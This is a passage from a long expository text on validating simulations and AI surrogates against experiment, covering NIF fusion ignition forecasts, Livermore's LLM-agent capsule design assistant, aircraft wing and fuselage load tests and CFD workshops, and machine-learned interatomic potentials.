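Over the following years, the physicists made the implosions more stable with new laser pulses, switched from plastic to diamond shells, and enlarged the capsule relative to the hohlraum. On 8 August 2021, a shot released 1.35 MJ from 1.9 MJ of laser light, about 70% of the energy required for ignition. Repeat shots with the same design yielded less, because every capsule has its own defects and the laser never fires in exactly the same way twice.

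These disappointing repeats turned out to be valuable because they showed how much the results of one design vary, which a single shot can't show.

Livermore's machine-learning group had already used past shots to correct simulations. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 160,000 simulations, so that it learned how quantities such as temperature and neutron yield vary together. They then retrained its last layers on real NIF shots so that it could convert a simulated result into the one NIF would probably measure. On seven recent shots kept out of the training, the average error was under 7%, compared with 110% for the uncorrected simulations. The simulations were designed to use little computing power, and the test shots had results similar to those of earlier shots. None of the shots had come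 near ignition, so a shot that ignited would have been unlike any real shot used to train the network.

For the December 2022 shot, the group used a different method that kept the physics simulation in the forecast and used past shots to estimate the flaws that go into it. Kustowski and colleagues describe the steps.

They first ran about 30,000 HYDRA simulations of the August 2021 capsule, varying eight inputs. Four were the timing of the shock waves, the strength and length of the X-ray pulse, and the amount of shell material mixed into the fuel. Three described how lopsided the X-rays were, and the last adjusted the share of more penetrating X-rays. Nobody can measure most of these inputs directly in a real shot.

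They then trained a neural-network surrogate on these runs because the next step needed about a million evaluations, which would have taken far too long with HYDRA.

That step was to work backwards from each real shot, the one in August 2021 and its repeats. NIF's instruments had recorded seven quantities, including the number of neutrons, the temperature and the size and shape of the hot spot. A computer searched for combinations of the eight inputs that would make the surrogate give the same readings. Many combinations fit about equally well, so the method, called Bayesian inference, produced a range of plausible flaws for each shot, with a probability for each combination. The team combined the results from all the shots into one description of how the flaws vary, including which ones tend to occur together.

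Finally, they applied these flaws to the new design, which had a slightly thicker shell and used 2.05 MJ of laser energy. They needed a new surrogate but might have only two weeks before a shot, too little time for another 30,000 simulations. Instead, they retrained the old surrogate on a few dozen simulations at carefully chosen points. They then ran the whole range of flaws through the retrained surrogate and took the share of predicted yields above the laser energy as the probability of ignition. According to the slides, this probability was 48% for the new design and 7% for the old one.

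The new design's advantage was its greater tolerance for flaws, and most of the credit for that belongs to human designers. A team under the physicist Annie Kritcher had used HYDRA to find that a thicker shell would reduce mixing, and had made the implosion more symmetrical. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* reports that machine learning was used only to forecast this shot, not to design it.

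The method makes the large assumption that flaws inferred from the old design will also occur in the new one. Some of those flaws may not be real. If HYDRA leaves out an effect that lowers the yield, the missing neutrons have to be attributed to something adjustable, such as extra mixing. The inferred mixing then includes some model discrepancy. This matters little if the missing effect lowers the yield of both designs by about as much. That was reasonable to assume in 2022, when the laser energy rose by 8% and the shell changed slightly, but it would be much riskier for a very different capsule.

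### 48, 50 or 74 percent?

Livermore has published several probabilities for this one shot, and they can't all be the forecast that its managers had before the laser fired.

On 13 December 2022, eight days after the shot, Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told a press conference that the pre-shot predictions had given a "better than 50% chance". *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, published by the laboratory the following June, reports that the team finished the analysis in late November, found a probability of just over one half, and showed the analysis to senior leaders a few days before the shot. A talk announcement from Imperial College London also gives a probability of around 50% a week before the shot.

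The higher figure comes from the journal *Science*. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) states in its abstract that the model predicted ignition before the experiment with a probability greater than 70%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the exact number as 74%. It also reports, paraphrasing co-author Kelli Humbird, that later changes to the model's physics had raised the predicted probability from 50% to 70%.

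| When Livermore gave the figure | August 2021 design | December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference, December 2022 | not given | better than 50% |
| Laboratory article, June 2023 | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Conference slides, November 2023 | 7% | 48% |
| *Science* paper, August 2025 | not given | over 70% |

The forecast made before the shot was therefore about 50%. The 74% came from a revised model and appeared after its developers knew that the shot had ignited. The revisions may well have been sound, since a better account of the physics should give a better probability. But the higher figure can't count as a successful prediction, and the abstract's wording is misleading on this point.

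The estimated chance of ignition for the old design fell from 17.3% to 7% between June and November 2023. That chance depends on the small share of cases in which everything goes well, so modest changes to a model can shift it a lot. The original forecast, too, is better read as "about even" than as exactly 48% or 50.2%.

### What one ignition can show

The shot on 5 December 2022 delivered 2.05 MJ of laser light to the target and released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to produce more energy than the laser delivered. Brian Spears, who led the forecasting work, recalled that the yield fell within the middle half of the predicted range, near its upper end.

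A forecast of about 50% is almost impossible to refute with one experiment, because it looks equally reasonable whether or not the capsule ignites. But the result can still be used to compare forecasts by the probability each gave to ignition. Ignition was about seven times as probable under the 48% forecast as under a 7% one, which is decent evidence that the new design was better than the old one. It was only about one and a half times as probable at 74% as at 48%, so the result hardly helps to choose between those two. A forecast of certain ignition would have done better than both by this measure. The overconfident designers of 2010 would therefore also have done better if they had repeated their prediction every year until it came true.

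Telling a true chance of 48% from one of 74%, with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer, would typically take about twenty shots of the same design. NIF can make perhaps two dozen ignition attempts a year, and its physicists usually have better uses for them than repeating one design.

The predicted range of yields is more informative than a yes-or-no prediction, because a result of 0.1 MJ or 20 MJ would have been strong evidence against the model. The actual yield of 3.15 MJ fell in the middle half of the predicted distribution, which is mildly encouraging, though half of all results should fall outside it even if the model is perfect. Humbird acknowledged in 2023 that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". HYDRA had also done well when used in the traditional way. It predicted a yield more than 2.5 times that of the previous shot, and the result was within its predicted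 range, so one shot can't show how much the machine learning added.

The forecast was still an advance on 2012. The earlier simulations had predicted success because they left out too many of the things that go wrong. The later forecast used measurements of those problems from actual shots and gave managers a probability to weigh against the cost of a shot.

### How later shots compared

Kustowski and colleagues reported in November 2023 that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design had validated the predictions. The sample must have been small, because the shots took place within less than a year and the facility, by the team's count, fires about ten full-scale fusion shots annually. The results support the forecast for designs close to the one that ignited.

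By late May 2025, NIF had achieved ignition eight times. *Igniting the future*, from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, lists the seven ignitions after the first.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
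| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 |

This run of successes makes it very unlikely that the first ignition was a fluke. It doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, because the list leaves out the shots that failed to ignite and the designs kept changing. For example, the first October 2023 shot ignited with the same laser energy as the August 2021 design, which the model had given a 7% chance of igniting. That was not a fair test of the 7% estimate, because the laboratory had better capsules by 2023.

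The table also shows how much the yield depends on the individual capsule. The July 2023 shot repeated the one from December 2022 with a cleaner capsule and yielded 23% more. The April 2025 shot repeated the February design and yielded 72% more, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes to a better target and better laser delivery. A simulation of the design alone could not have predicted that difference. It would also need measurements of the particular capsule, and exactly how the laser will fire can't be known in advance. NIF's staff scan capsules with X-rays and count their defects, but Kritcher said in 2022 that defects were the main driver of performance and among the hardest things to model.

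Given this much variation, a useful forecast has to cover a wide range of yields. For one untested design, Kustowski and colleagues predicted an 83% chance of ignition, with the middle half of predicted yields between 2.8 and 7.3 MJ. For another, they predicted a 93% chance, with the middle half between 6.0 and 9.9 MJ. NIF could eventually test published forecasts like these properly by firing each design several times and reporting every result.

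Simulation also led to some of the improvements. The diamond shells contain a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. In older capsules, the tungsten began and ended abruptly. HYDRA runs showed that these sharp boundaries increased mixing and that a gradual transition would reduce it. The laboratory took years to learn how to make such shells, and the next shot yielded 30% more than the July 2023 repeat.

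Livermore's plan to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ will test the simulations much harder. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) expects the upgrade to produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy, with operation starting in 2032 if funding holds. That would be at least three and a half times the current record, from 25% more laser energy than the record shot used. The jump is physically plausible because, once a capsule burns well, extra heating causes more fusion, which adds more heat. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) also notes that higher laser energy makes results less variable. But there are no shots at 2.6 MJ to check the codes against, and physicists last relied on them so far beyond the data in 2009. Many more experiments have corrected the codes since then, so a miss as large as that one is unlikely, but it would be unwise to treat 30 MJ as more than a good estimate.

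In the meantime, the laboratory has lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ because debris was damaging the final optics. This is a precaution until repairs are further along.

### AI agents as capsule designers

In 2022, AI only forecast how a human design would perform, but Livermore has since begun to use it for the design work itself. The main project in this effort is the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA), a group of AI agents built on large language models. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes the system.

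A person states a goal in ordinary English, and a planning agent divides it into tasks. One agent writes the input files for a physics code called MARBL, another submits the jobs to a supercomputer and restarts those that fail, and a third analyzes the results and chooses what to try next. The system can also train its own surrogate, typically on about 3,000 simulations for a design with five adjustable parameters. A simulation takes about five minutes and the surrogate takes about two microseconds, so the agents can try far more designs with the surrogate.

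In one demonstration, MADA ran nine rounds of 20 designs each. After every round, the language model analyzed plots of the fuel's temperature and density, which included a curve marking the ignition threshold, to work out which layers to make thicker or thinner. The early designs were scattered widely, but by the ninth round all 20 were above the threshold. In another demonstration, reported by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2026, a designer gave the system a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a written request. The system set up the simulation, ran thousands of variations and produced a new target design.

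This saves skilled people a lot of work, and it may turn up ideas they would have missed. But the ignition was simulated, and human designers had already found capsules that ignited in simulation before 2012. An agent using the codes of that time would probably have found them too, and faster. It might have been worse than the human designers at picking capsules that work in practice, because a thorough search for the highest simulated yield tends to favour designs whose yield the code overestimates.

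Shachar and colleagues write that using MADA for real NIF shots would first require calibration to experimental data, estimates of uncertainty, a treatment of model discrepancy, and validation. They also warn against simply maximising the energy, since the resulting design may fail if the inputs change slightly. Kustowski and colleagues suggest a remedy that would suit such a system, testing each candidate design against the flaws inferred from real shots and preferring those that still work. MADA's published demonstration did not include that step.

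*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) notes that fast surrogate models of fusion implosions often still lack reliable uncertainty estimates, and proposes a way to add error bands that widen where the surrogate is less certain. If the surrogate was trained only on simulations, these bands don't account for errors in the simulation code itself. Only shots can reveal those errors, and with two dozen ignition attempts a year, the data accumulate slowly no matter how fast the agents produce designs.

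## Aircraft: which tests can calculation replace?

NASA fired foam at a shuttle wing only after the accident, and nobody can now test a complete warhead. Aircraft makers, by contrast, expect to sell hundreds of copies of a design, so they can afford to destroy one in testing before the others carry passengers. These tests show fairly directly how far engineers can trust a strength calculation. Airflow is harder to calculate. Computer codes predict the drag of a cruising airliner well, but their predictions still differ widely for the lift its wing produces just before it stalls.

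### From small samples to a whole airframe

Engineers test a new aircraft structure in stages. They first pull, squash and bend small samples of each material to measure its stiffness and strength. They use these measurements as parameters in a finite element model, which splits the structure into small pieces, as LS-DYNA did with the shuttle's wing panel. They then test parts, such as a stiffened panel or a section of fuselage, and finally a complete airframe. At every stage they compare the measured strains with the calculated ones and correct the model before relying on it for the next, larger test. For the 787, Boeing reports more than 100,000 tests at smaller scales, as well as tests of major fuselage sections, the outer wing and the full aircraft.

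Limit load is the highest load an aircraft should ever meet in service. For the 787's wing, it was roughly 2.5 times the force of gravity, according to MIT Technology Review. Regulators require the structure to withstand ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load, for at least three seconds. In a 2019 test of the 777X, weighted pulleys bent the wings upward more than 28 feet (8.5 m), about three times as far as they bend in normal flight.

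Enough ordinary flights can also crack a structure, so another airframe spends years going through simulated flights. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) reports that the 777-9's fatigue test, meant to cover three lifetimes of service, had passed 63,000 cycles by July 2026.

### Three tests that fell short

| Aircraft | Load when damage appeared | What gave way | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380, 2006 | 1.45 to 1.5 times limit load | Wing, between the two engines | At most minor reinforcement, no retest |
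| Boeing 787, 2009 | Just above limit load | Join between wing and body | New fittings at 34 places, two retests |
| Boeing 777X, 2019 | 1.48 times limit load | Underside of the fuselage, behind the wing | Local reinforcement, with analysis expected to replace a retest |

The model predicted the A380 result well. FlightGlobal's *Airbus A380 test wing breaks just below ultimate load target* quotes Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, as saying that the wing broke within 3% of the target. Airbus had trimmed weight until the calculation showed no margin at ultimate load, so the model had in effect predicted failure at 1.5 times limit load. However good the model is, a designer who leaves no margin has perhaps an even chance of failing the test, because any overestimate of the wing's strength means it breaks too early.

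The 777X came even closer to the target. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test* reports that it failed at 99% of ultimate load. The test bent the wings up and the ends of the fuselage down, which squeezed the bottom of the fuselage until the aluminium skin there buckled and tore. Pressurised cabin air then burst out, ripped the skin up one side and blew out a passenger door. Boeing had expected the structure to hold, so its calculation overestimated the strength by at least 1%, and by more if the model had shown a margin there.

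The 787's model was off by far more. The plane's wings have a carbon-fibre composite skin, stiffened in each upper surface by 17 long rods called stringers. In the spring of 2009 Boeing bent the wings to limit load, and just beyond it the composite layers at the stringer ends began to separate. Gates's *Dreamliner deferred* reported matching damage on the fuselage side of the wing join. According to Aerospace Testing International, Boeing's models had not predicted the problem. Load was building up at the stringer ends instead of passing through the titanium fasteners as the designers had intended. Boeing blamed manufacturing, though insiders said the design was at fault.

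Boeing had already tested a 787 wing box to destruction in November 2008 without discovering this weakness. The damage appeared where a wing made by one Japanese company met a centre section made by another, and a test of one part reveals little about how load crosses into the next. The repair included U-shaped cutouts at the stringer ends, which steered load towards the titanium fittings. Boeing bent the wings to limit load again on 30 November 2009, with no separation, and the 787 first flew two weeks later, about six months late. It passed the ultimate load test in March 2010. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing would add the fittings to the first 49 aircraft and expected to introduce a redesigned join on the fiftieth.

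These three tests are well known because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate. Other aircraft have passed, such as the original 777, whose wings broke at 1.54 times limit load in 1995, just above the requirement.

### Where regulators accept analysis

In certification by analysis, a manufacturer uses calculation instead of a test to show a regulator that an aircraft meets a requirement. Section 25.307 of the US airworthiness standards permits this for an aircraft's strength only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure.

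The responses to the three failures fit that principle. FlightGlobal reported that the co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company had ruled out repeating the A380 test. The broken wings were the first set built, and Airbus had since refined the design. It planned to calibrate its model with the test results, then use the model to prove that the production wings were strong enough. Garcia also expected to extrapolate the results to new versions of the aircraft over the next 40 to 50 years.

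For the 777X, an engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), speaking anonymously, expected Boeing to compare its models with the measurements taken on the way to 99%, reinforce the weak area and prove the last 1% by analysis. This is a much shorter extrapolation than the use of Crater on Columbia's foam. It still carries some risk, because a stiffer patch draws load towards itself and changes the stresses around it. Boeing physically tested the repair for the 787, where the model had missed the problem altogether.

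Calculation has almost completely replaced the full-size mock-ups that aircraft makers used to build to check whether parts would fit together. Boeing designed the original 777 entirely on computers and at first built mock-ups to check the software. AIN's *777X Changes Force Boeing to Learn Lessons From Past Mistakes* (2026) reports that the parts lined up more accurately than a physical engineering team could have managed, so Boeing cancelled the remaining mock-ups. Whether two parts fit depends on geometry, so there is no uncertain physics for a simulation to leave out.

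Flight tests are different. Boeing has more than 30 finished 777-9s in storage, some since 2020, and must modify every one before delivery. Some changes incorporate better production methods, and others fix problems that engineers found during certification.

### Why airflow is hard to compute

A wing produces more lift as it tilts up into the oncoming air. Lift grows almost in proportion to this tilt, the angle of attack, until the air can no longer follow the wing's upper surface and separates from it. Beyond some angle, the wing stalls and loses lift. For take-off and landing, pilots extend slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, which raise the maximum lift and let the aircraft fly more slowly. Engineers compare wings of different sizes with the lift coefficient:

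lift coefficient = lift / (½ × air density × speed² × wing area)

The drag coefficient is the same expression with drag in place of lift.

Physicists have known the equations for moving air since the nineteenth century, but turbulence makes them hard to solve. Air flowing over a wing forms eddies that range from metres across to a small fraction of a millimetre, and the small ones affect the large ones. This range widens with the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity and is higher for larger and faster aircraft. By a rough textbook estimate, the number of grid points needed to simulate every eddy is proportional to the Reynolds number to the power 9/4. For a wind-tunnel model at a Reynolds number of 5.5 million, that is about 1.5 quadrillion points. Detailed simulations of such a model in 2022 typically used 150 to 600 million.

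Most engineering codes therefore compute only the average flow, a method called Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS). But the average speed isn't enough to calculate the momentum that the air carries, which depends on the square of the speed. If the air at one point spends half its time at 8 m/s and half at 12 m/s, its average speed is 10 m/s, but the average of the squares is 104, not 100. The extra 4 comes from fluctuations that a RANS code doesn't compute, so a turbulence model has to estimate it from the average flow. Researchers have tuned the constants in the model's formulas on experiments, mostly with simple flows. Like any calibrated model, it is less reliable for flows very different from those, such as separated flow over a wing with slats and flaps.

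The main alternative to RANS is large-eddy simulation, which computes the large eddies and models only the small ones. Close to the wing's surface even the important eddies are tiny, so practical versions either use an approximate formula there, which is called wall-modelled simulation, or switch to RANS, which is called hybrid simulation. In *Sensitivities of Free-Air RANS and DDES Methods on the High-Lift NASA CRM* (2024), Zauner, Sansica and colleagues found that RANS could not reproduce the flow near maximum lift, even on large grids. A hybrid method came within about 5% of the measured maximum lift but needed ten times as much computation.

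### Codes against wind tunnels

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) runs workshops in which groups compute the flow over the same aircraft and compare their results with each other and usually with wind-tunnel data. One series focuses on drag at cruise, where the air mostly follows the wing. Its organisers consider this kind of prediction "generally achievable" (AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop, *DPW-8 & AePW-4 Workshop Update*, 2024). In the seventh workshop, the codes gave consistent results up to a lift coefficient of about 0.61, where the aircraft's nose starts to pitch up, but their results differed significantly beyond that point (AIAA Drag Prediction Workshop, *AVIATION 2024 Touch Base*, 2024). AIAA scheduled the eighth workshop for June 2026, with plans to present the key findings in 2027 (Chwalowski, *AePW-4 High-Angle Working Group Meeting*, 2026).

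The other series has dealt with slats and flaps since 2010. Its fifth workshop, in August 2024, used a NASA research model that resembles a modern airliner. In the simplest case, a wing and body without slats or flaps, RANS codes that used the same turbulence model and had properly converged agreed very closely, with lift coefficients between 1.076 and 1.080. The spread was five times as wide when other turbulence models and less careful runs were included. Wall-modelled simulations clustered around two values, 1.02 and 1.08. The participants had no wind-tunnel data for this case, so the close agreement counts as verification but not validation.

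The table gives the scatter in the lift coefficient for the full landing configuration, from the High Lift Prediction Workshop's *Committee Summary* (2024). Scatter is about 3.5 standard deviations, which would be the full range of the results if they were evenly spread.

| Method | Scatter at low angle of attack | Scatter near maximum lift |
|---|---|---|
| RANS | 0.097 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid | 0.255 | 0.19 |
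| Wall-modelled | 0.167 | 0.19 |

The organisers would expect two wind tunnels to agree within about 0.01. The maximum lift coefficient of this aircraft is roughly 2.4, so the RANS scatter near stall is about a fifth of that value. A wing with a fifth less maximum lift would have to fly about 12% faster to avoid stalling. The newer methods are clearly better near stall, but not at low angles of attack, where the flaps carry the most load. Adding the flaps caused more disagreement than adding any other component.

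The comparison was also not fully blind. The organisers had released measurements for two of the four aircraft configurations in October 2023, ten months before the meeting. Participants who have seen the measurements can choose settings that reproduce them, perhaps without meaning to, so the scatter might have been larger in a blind test.

Matching the measured lift isn't enough either. Reviewing the earlier meetings in *High-Lift Prediction Workshops*, Rumsey (2024) concludes that when RANS came close to the measured maximum lift in 2017, it was typically for the wrong reasons. The codes predicted too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the body, and the two errors partly cancelled. On another wing, the same codes could easily be wrong. In 2024, every RANS result still had false patches of separated flow behind the brackets that hold the slats, while all the large-eddy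 and hybrid results looked more realistic.

Some of the disagreement in the earlier workshops came from the programs. In 2017, only 6 of 19 programs passed a check of whether they implemented the most popular turbulence model correctly. By 2022, all but two submissions passed a similar check, yet the verified programs still disagreed on the full aircraft.

### When is the model to blame?

A gap between simulation and measurement doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong. The grid may have been too coarse, the tunnel's airspeed may have differed slightly from the value in the simulation, or the instruments may have been off. A standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers deals with this by comparing the error with the combined uncertainty from these three sources:

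error = simulation − measurement

combined uncertainty = √(numerical² + input² + measurement²)

Suppose a code gives a drag coefficient of 0.0275 and the wind tunnel gives 0.0265, an error of 0.0010. The numerical uncertainty is 0.0003, the input uncertainty 0.0004 and the measurement uncertainty 0.0002, which combine to about 0.0005. The error is nearly twice that, which suggests a problem with the model, most likely the turbulence model or a missing detail of the shape. If the three uncertainties are standard deviations, a perfect model would still produce an error this large about 6% of the time, so a careful engineer would want a second comparison before changing the model.

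A less precise experiment would make the same model look better. If the measurement uncertainty were 0.0012, the combined uncertainty would rise to 0.0013 and the error of 0.0010 would fall within it, although the model would be no more accurate.

Near stall, engineers often can't apply the formula properly because they don't know the numerical uncertainty. In the 2024 workshop, the RANS results at maximum lift did not settle as participants refined their grids, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the grids were still too coarse or the turbulence models couldn't capture the flow.

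### AI surrogates for airflow

Large-eddy simulation takes too much computation to try out thousands of wing shapes, so it is an obvious target for faster surrogate models. Ashton, Clark and colleagues (2026) ran 1,800 wall-modelled simulations of the same NASA research aircraft for *HiLiftAeroML*, a project of NVIDIA, Boeing and the software company Cadence. The simulations covered 180 slat and flap settings at ten angles of attack from 4 to 22 degrees, and each used 300 to 500 million grid cells. The team then trained two neural networks to predict the pressure, friction and airflow for settings left out of the training data.

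The table shows the GeoTransolver network's results. The score for lift is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one.

| What the network had to predict | Error in surface pressure | Lift score (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases left out of training | 4.5% | 0.99 |
| New slat and flap settings | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Larger deflections than in training | 4.6% | 0.99 |
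| Random cases, after training on only 35 simulations | 42% | 0.54 |
| Higher angles of attack than in training | 49% | −2.9 |
| Stalled flow, outside the training regime | 40% | −0.1 |

The network still worked at larger deflections because the flow stayed similar. It failed at higher angles because the flow there separates in ways that were absent from its training data. The second network did even worse there, with a lift score of −18. An engineer could use such a surrogate to narrow down slat and flap settings within the range of the training data, but it would be a mistake to use it to find the stall angle of a wing whose stall nobody has simulated.

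All these scores compare the networks with other simulations, not with wind-tunnel measurements. The team did a limited check of the simulations themselves, comparing lift, drag and pitching moment with wind-tunnel measurements for one landing configuration at three angles of attack, and found reasonable agreement. Ashton and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish the same accuracy for every geometry. Their simulations use a Reynolds number of 1.6 million, that of a small wind-tunnel model, while the 2024 workshop went up to 30 million to approach real flight.

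Researchers could check the surrogates directly and fairly cheaply, since wind-tunnel data already exist for this aircraft. They could train a network without the simulations that match the measured configurations, compare its predictions for those configurations with the wind-tunnel data, and report the error using the formula above.

Most other public data sets are a weaker starting point. Ashton and colleagues list six more for wings and whole aircraft, each with between 149 and 30,000 simulations, and all six use RANS. RANS is probably adequate for cruise, but near stall, a network trained on it would learn to reproduce incorrect flow separation.

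Other researchers use machine learning inside the simulation to replace the approximate formula for the air next to the surface. This work is compared more with experiments. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) compares a learned formula with measurements of air flowing over a smooth bump, and also tests it on the NASA aircraft with slats and flaps. Both the learned formula and the conventional one deviated significantly from the reference data near and beyond stall.

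Even a perfect surrogate would speed up only part of the process. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address about 30% of what slows down commercial aviation. The rest is prototypes, physical tests, regulators, factories and fleet replacement. If that 30% took no time, the whole process would take 70% as long, a speedup of about 1.4 times. The 30% is only an illustration, and it could grow if regulators accepted analysis in place of more tests. At 65%, the maximum speedup would be nearly three times.

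## AI models of atoms: accurate compared with what?

The neural networks that predict airflow over a wing learned from simulations, and their developers tested them against other simulations. Materials scientists train and test networks in much the same way to predict the forces between atoms. The best of these networks now match the standard quantum calculation about as closely as independent databases of that calculation match each other. Their predictions often agree less well with measured densities, stiffnesses and melting points, partly because the quantum calculation is itself an approximation.

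### From electrons to a trained network

A material's density, stiffness and melting point depend on how its energy changes when its atoms move. Physicists have to approximate that energy because calculating it exactly from the Schrödinger equation takes too much computation.

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate quantum method for calculating the energy of a set of atoms. It works with the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space, instead of following every electron separately. In theory the density determines the lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, which comes from the way electrons avoid one another. Anyone who runs a DFT calculation has to choose an approximate formula for this part, called the functional. The most common functional, PBE, dates from 1996. A newer one, r²SCAN, is usually more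 accurate for solids but needs more computing time.

Each functional has characteristic errors. PBE tends to make crystals slightly too large. Neither PBE nor r²SCAN properly includes van der Waals attraction, a weak pull that holds layers and molecules together. Grey arsenic consists of stacked layers, and *Medium-range structural order in amorphous arsenic* (2025) reports that r²SCAN makes its repeating unit 45% too tall. Adding a term for the missing attraction reduces the error to under 3%. r²SCAN without that term came within 1.3% of the measured height when the calculation used a very coarse grid, but this match was accidental. Refining the grid, which should make a calculation more reliable, raised the error to 45%.

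Density functional theory (DFT) is too slow for more than a few hundred atoms. A machine-learned potential is a neural network that approximates DFT with a tiny fraction of the computation. It takes the elements and positions of the atoms and returns their energy and the force on each one. Universal potentials cover most of the periodic table.

### Two errors in one number

The gap between such a potential and a measurement has two parts:

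potential − experiment = (potential − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

The first bracket is the imitation error, and the second is DFT's own error. Even a perfect imitation would remove only the first. For example, *Phase field dislocation dynamics prediction of stacking fault widths in Cu-Al Alloys* (2026) reports that PBE overestimates the spacing of the atoms in copper-aluminium alloys, and that a potential trained on PBE does too. The two errors can also have opposite signs, so a poor imitation may agree better with experiment than a good one.

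The relative size of the two errors depends on the property. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compares both PBE calculations and a potential trained on PBE against reference values for simple molecules and solids. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Property | PBE calculation | Potential trained on PBE |
|---|---|---|
| Atomization energy (splitting a molecule into atoms) | 0.18 eV per atom | 0.37 eV per atom |
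| Cohesive energy (splitting a solid into atoms) | 0.26 eV per atom | 0.53 eV per atom |
| Lattice constant (size of a crystal's repeating unit) | 0.08 Å | 0.08 Å |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 16.5 GPa | 18.4 GPa |

The potential's errors on lattice constants are no larger than PBE's own, so imitating PBE more closely would hardly reduce them. Its errors on the two energies are twice as large as PBE's. Those energies involve isolated atoms, while most of the training data consists of slightly disturbed solids.

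### Passing the test on DFT data

To train a potential, developers collect arrangements of atoms with energies and forces computed by DFT. One popular dataset, OMat24, contains 118 million arrangements. The network gives each atom an energy based on its neighbours and adds these energies to get the total. Most designs calculate the force on an atom from how steeply the total energy changes as that atom moves. Training adjusts the network until its energies and forces match DFT, and the developers then test it on arrangements they held out of training.

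This kind of test can now barely distinguish the best potentials. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) tested 14 potentials on 1.45 million alloy structures from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of them had trained on. They first checked how well AFLOW agrees with two other databases that also use PBE. The median differences on shared structures were 6 to 8 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, but some large disagreements raised the averages to between 16 and 30 meV. On the structures AFLOW shares with the closer of the two databases, the average difference from AFLOW was 15.1 meV per atom for the best potential and 16.4 for the other database. Errors smaller than that are weak evidence of which potential describes PBE better, and none of these comparisons involves a physical measurement.

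A good average can also hide serious errors. When an ion squeezes between its neighbours, the outcome depends on a few atoms in strained positions, but thousands of unstrained atoms dilute their errors in the average. *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) broke down the force errors of 11 potentials. One of them, UMA, predicted the size of the DFT force to within 0.01 eV/Å for 15% of atoms, which was among the better results. But it also had the largest share of atoms with errors above 5 eV/Å, at 0.65%, and one such error can ruin a long simulation.

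Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, isolated the imitation error by training networks on simple formulas instead of DFT, so the right answer was known exactly. For argon, an older type of network had smaller force errors than MACE, a newer design. But the older network failed to reproduce the strong repulsion between two atoms at close range, and its simulation of the liquid showed clear signs of instability, while MACE reproduced the liquid well.

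So developers also need to run long simulations to see whether the atoms behave sensibly. *MLIP Arena* (2025) simulates heating random mixtures of atoms from 300 to 3,000 K while raising the pressure to 500 GPa, about five million times atmospheric pressure. Many of the earlier potentials could not complete this test. The benchmark also simulates hydrogen combustion, and a potential's accuracy on crystals did not predict how well it handled the reaction.

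### Comparing potentials with measurements

*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared potentials with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Two older potentials, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of the minerals, either because the simulation broke down or a result was off by more than 100%. Orb and MatterSim completed every simulation. But even the best potentials had density errors above the 2 to 3% that the team considers acceptable. UMA, which was trained on about 500 million structures, had an average density error of 5.3%.

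The team also looked up the DFT densities for ten of the minerals. DFT was off by 2.5% on average, and the potentials that imitate it were off by 5.2%, roughly twice as much. The sample is small, but the result suggests that better training could make the predicted densities considerably more accurate without any change to DFT.

The potentials predicted stiffness less accurately. Most of the stable ones missed the simplest elastic constant, which describes stretching along one axis, by 20 to 25%, and errors for the other constants reached about 45%. Orb's errors were above 80% for every constant. Stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as a crystal deforms, and a network that predicts the forces roughly correctly can still have large errors in their rate of change. The tested version of Orb also predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, which probably increased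 its errors.

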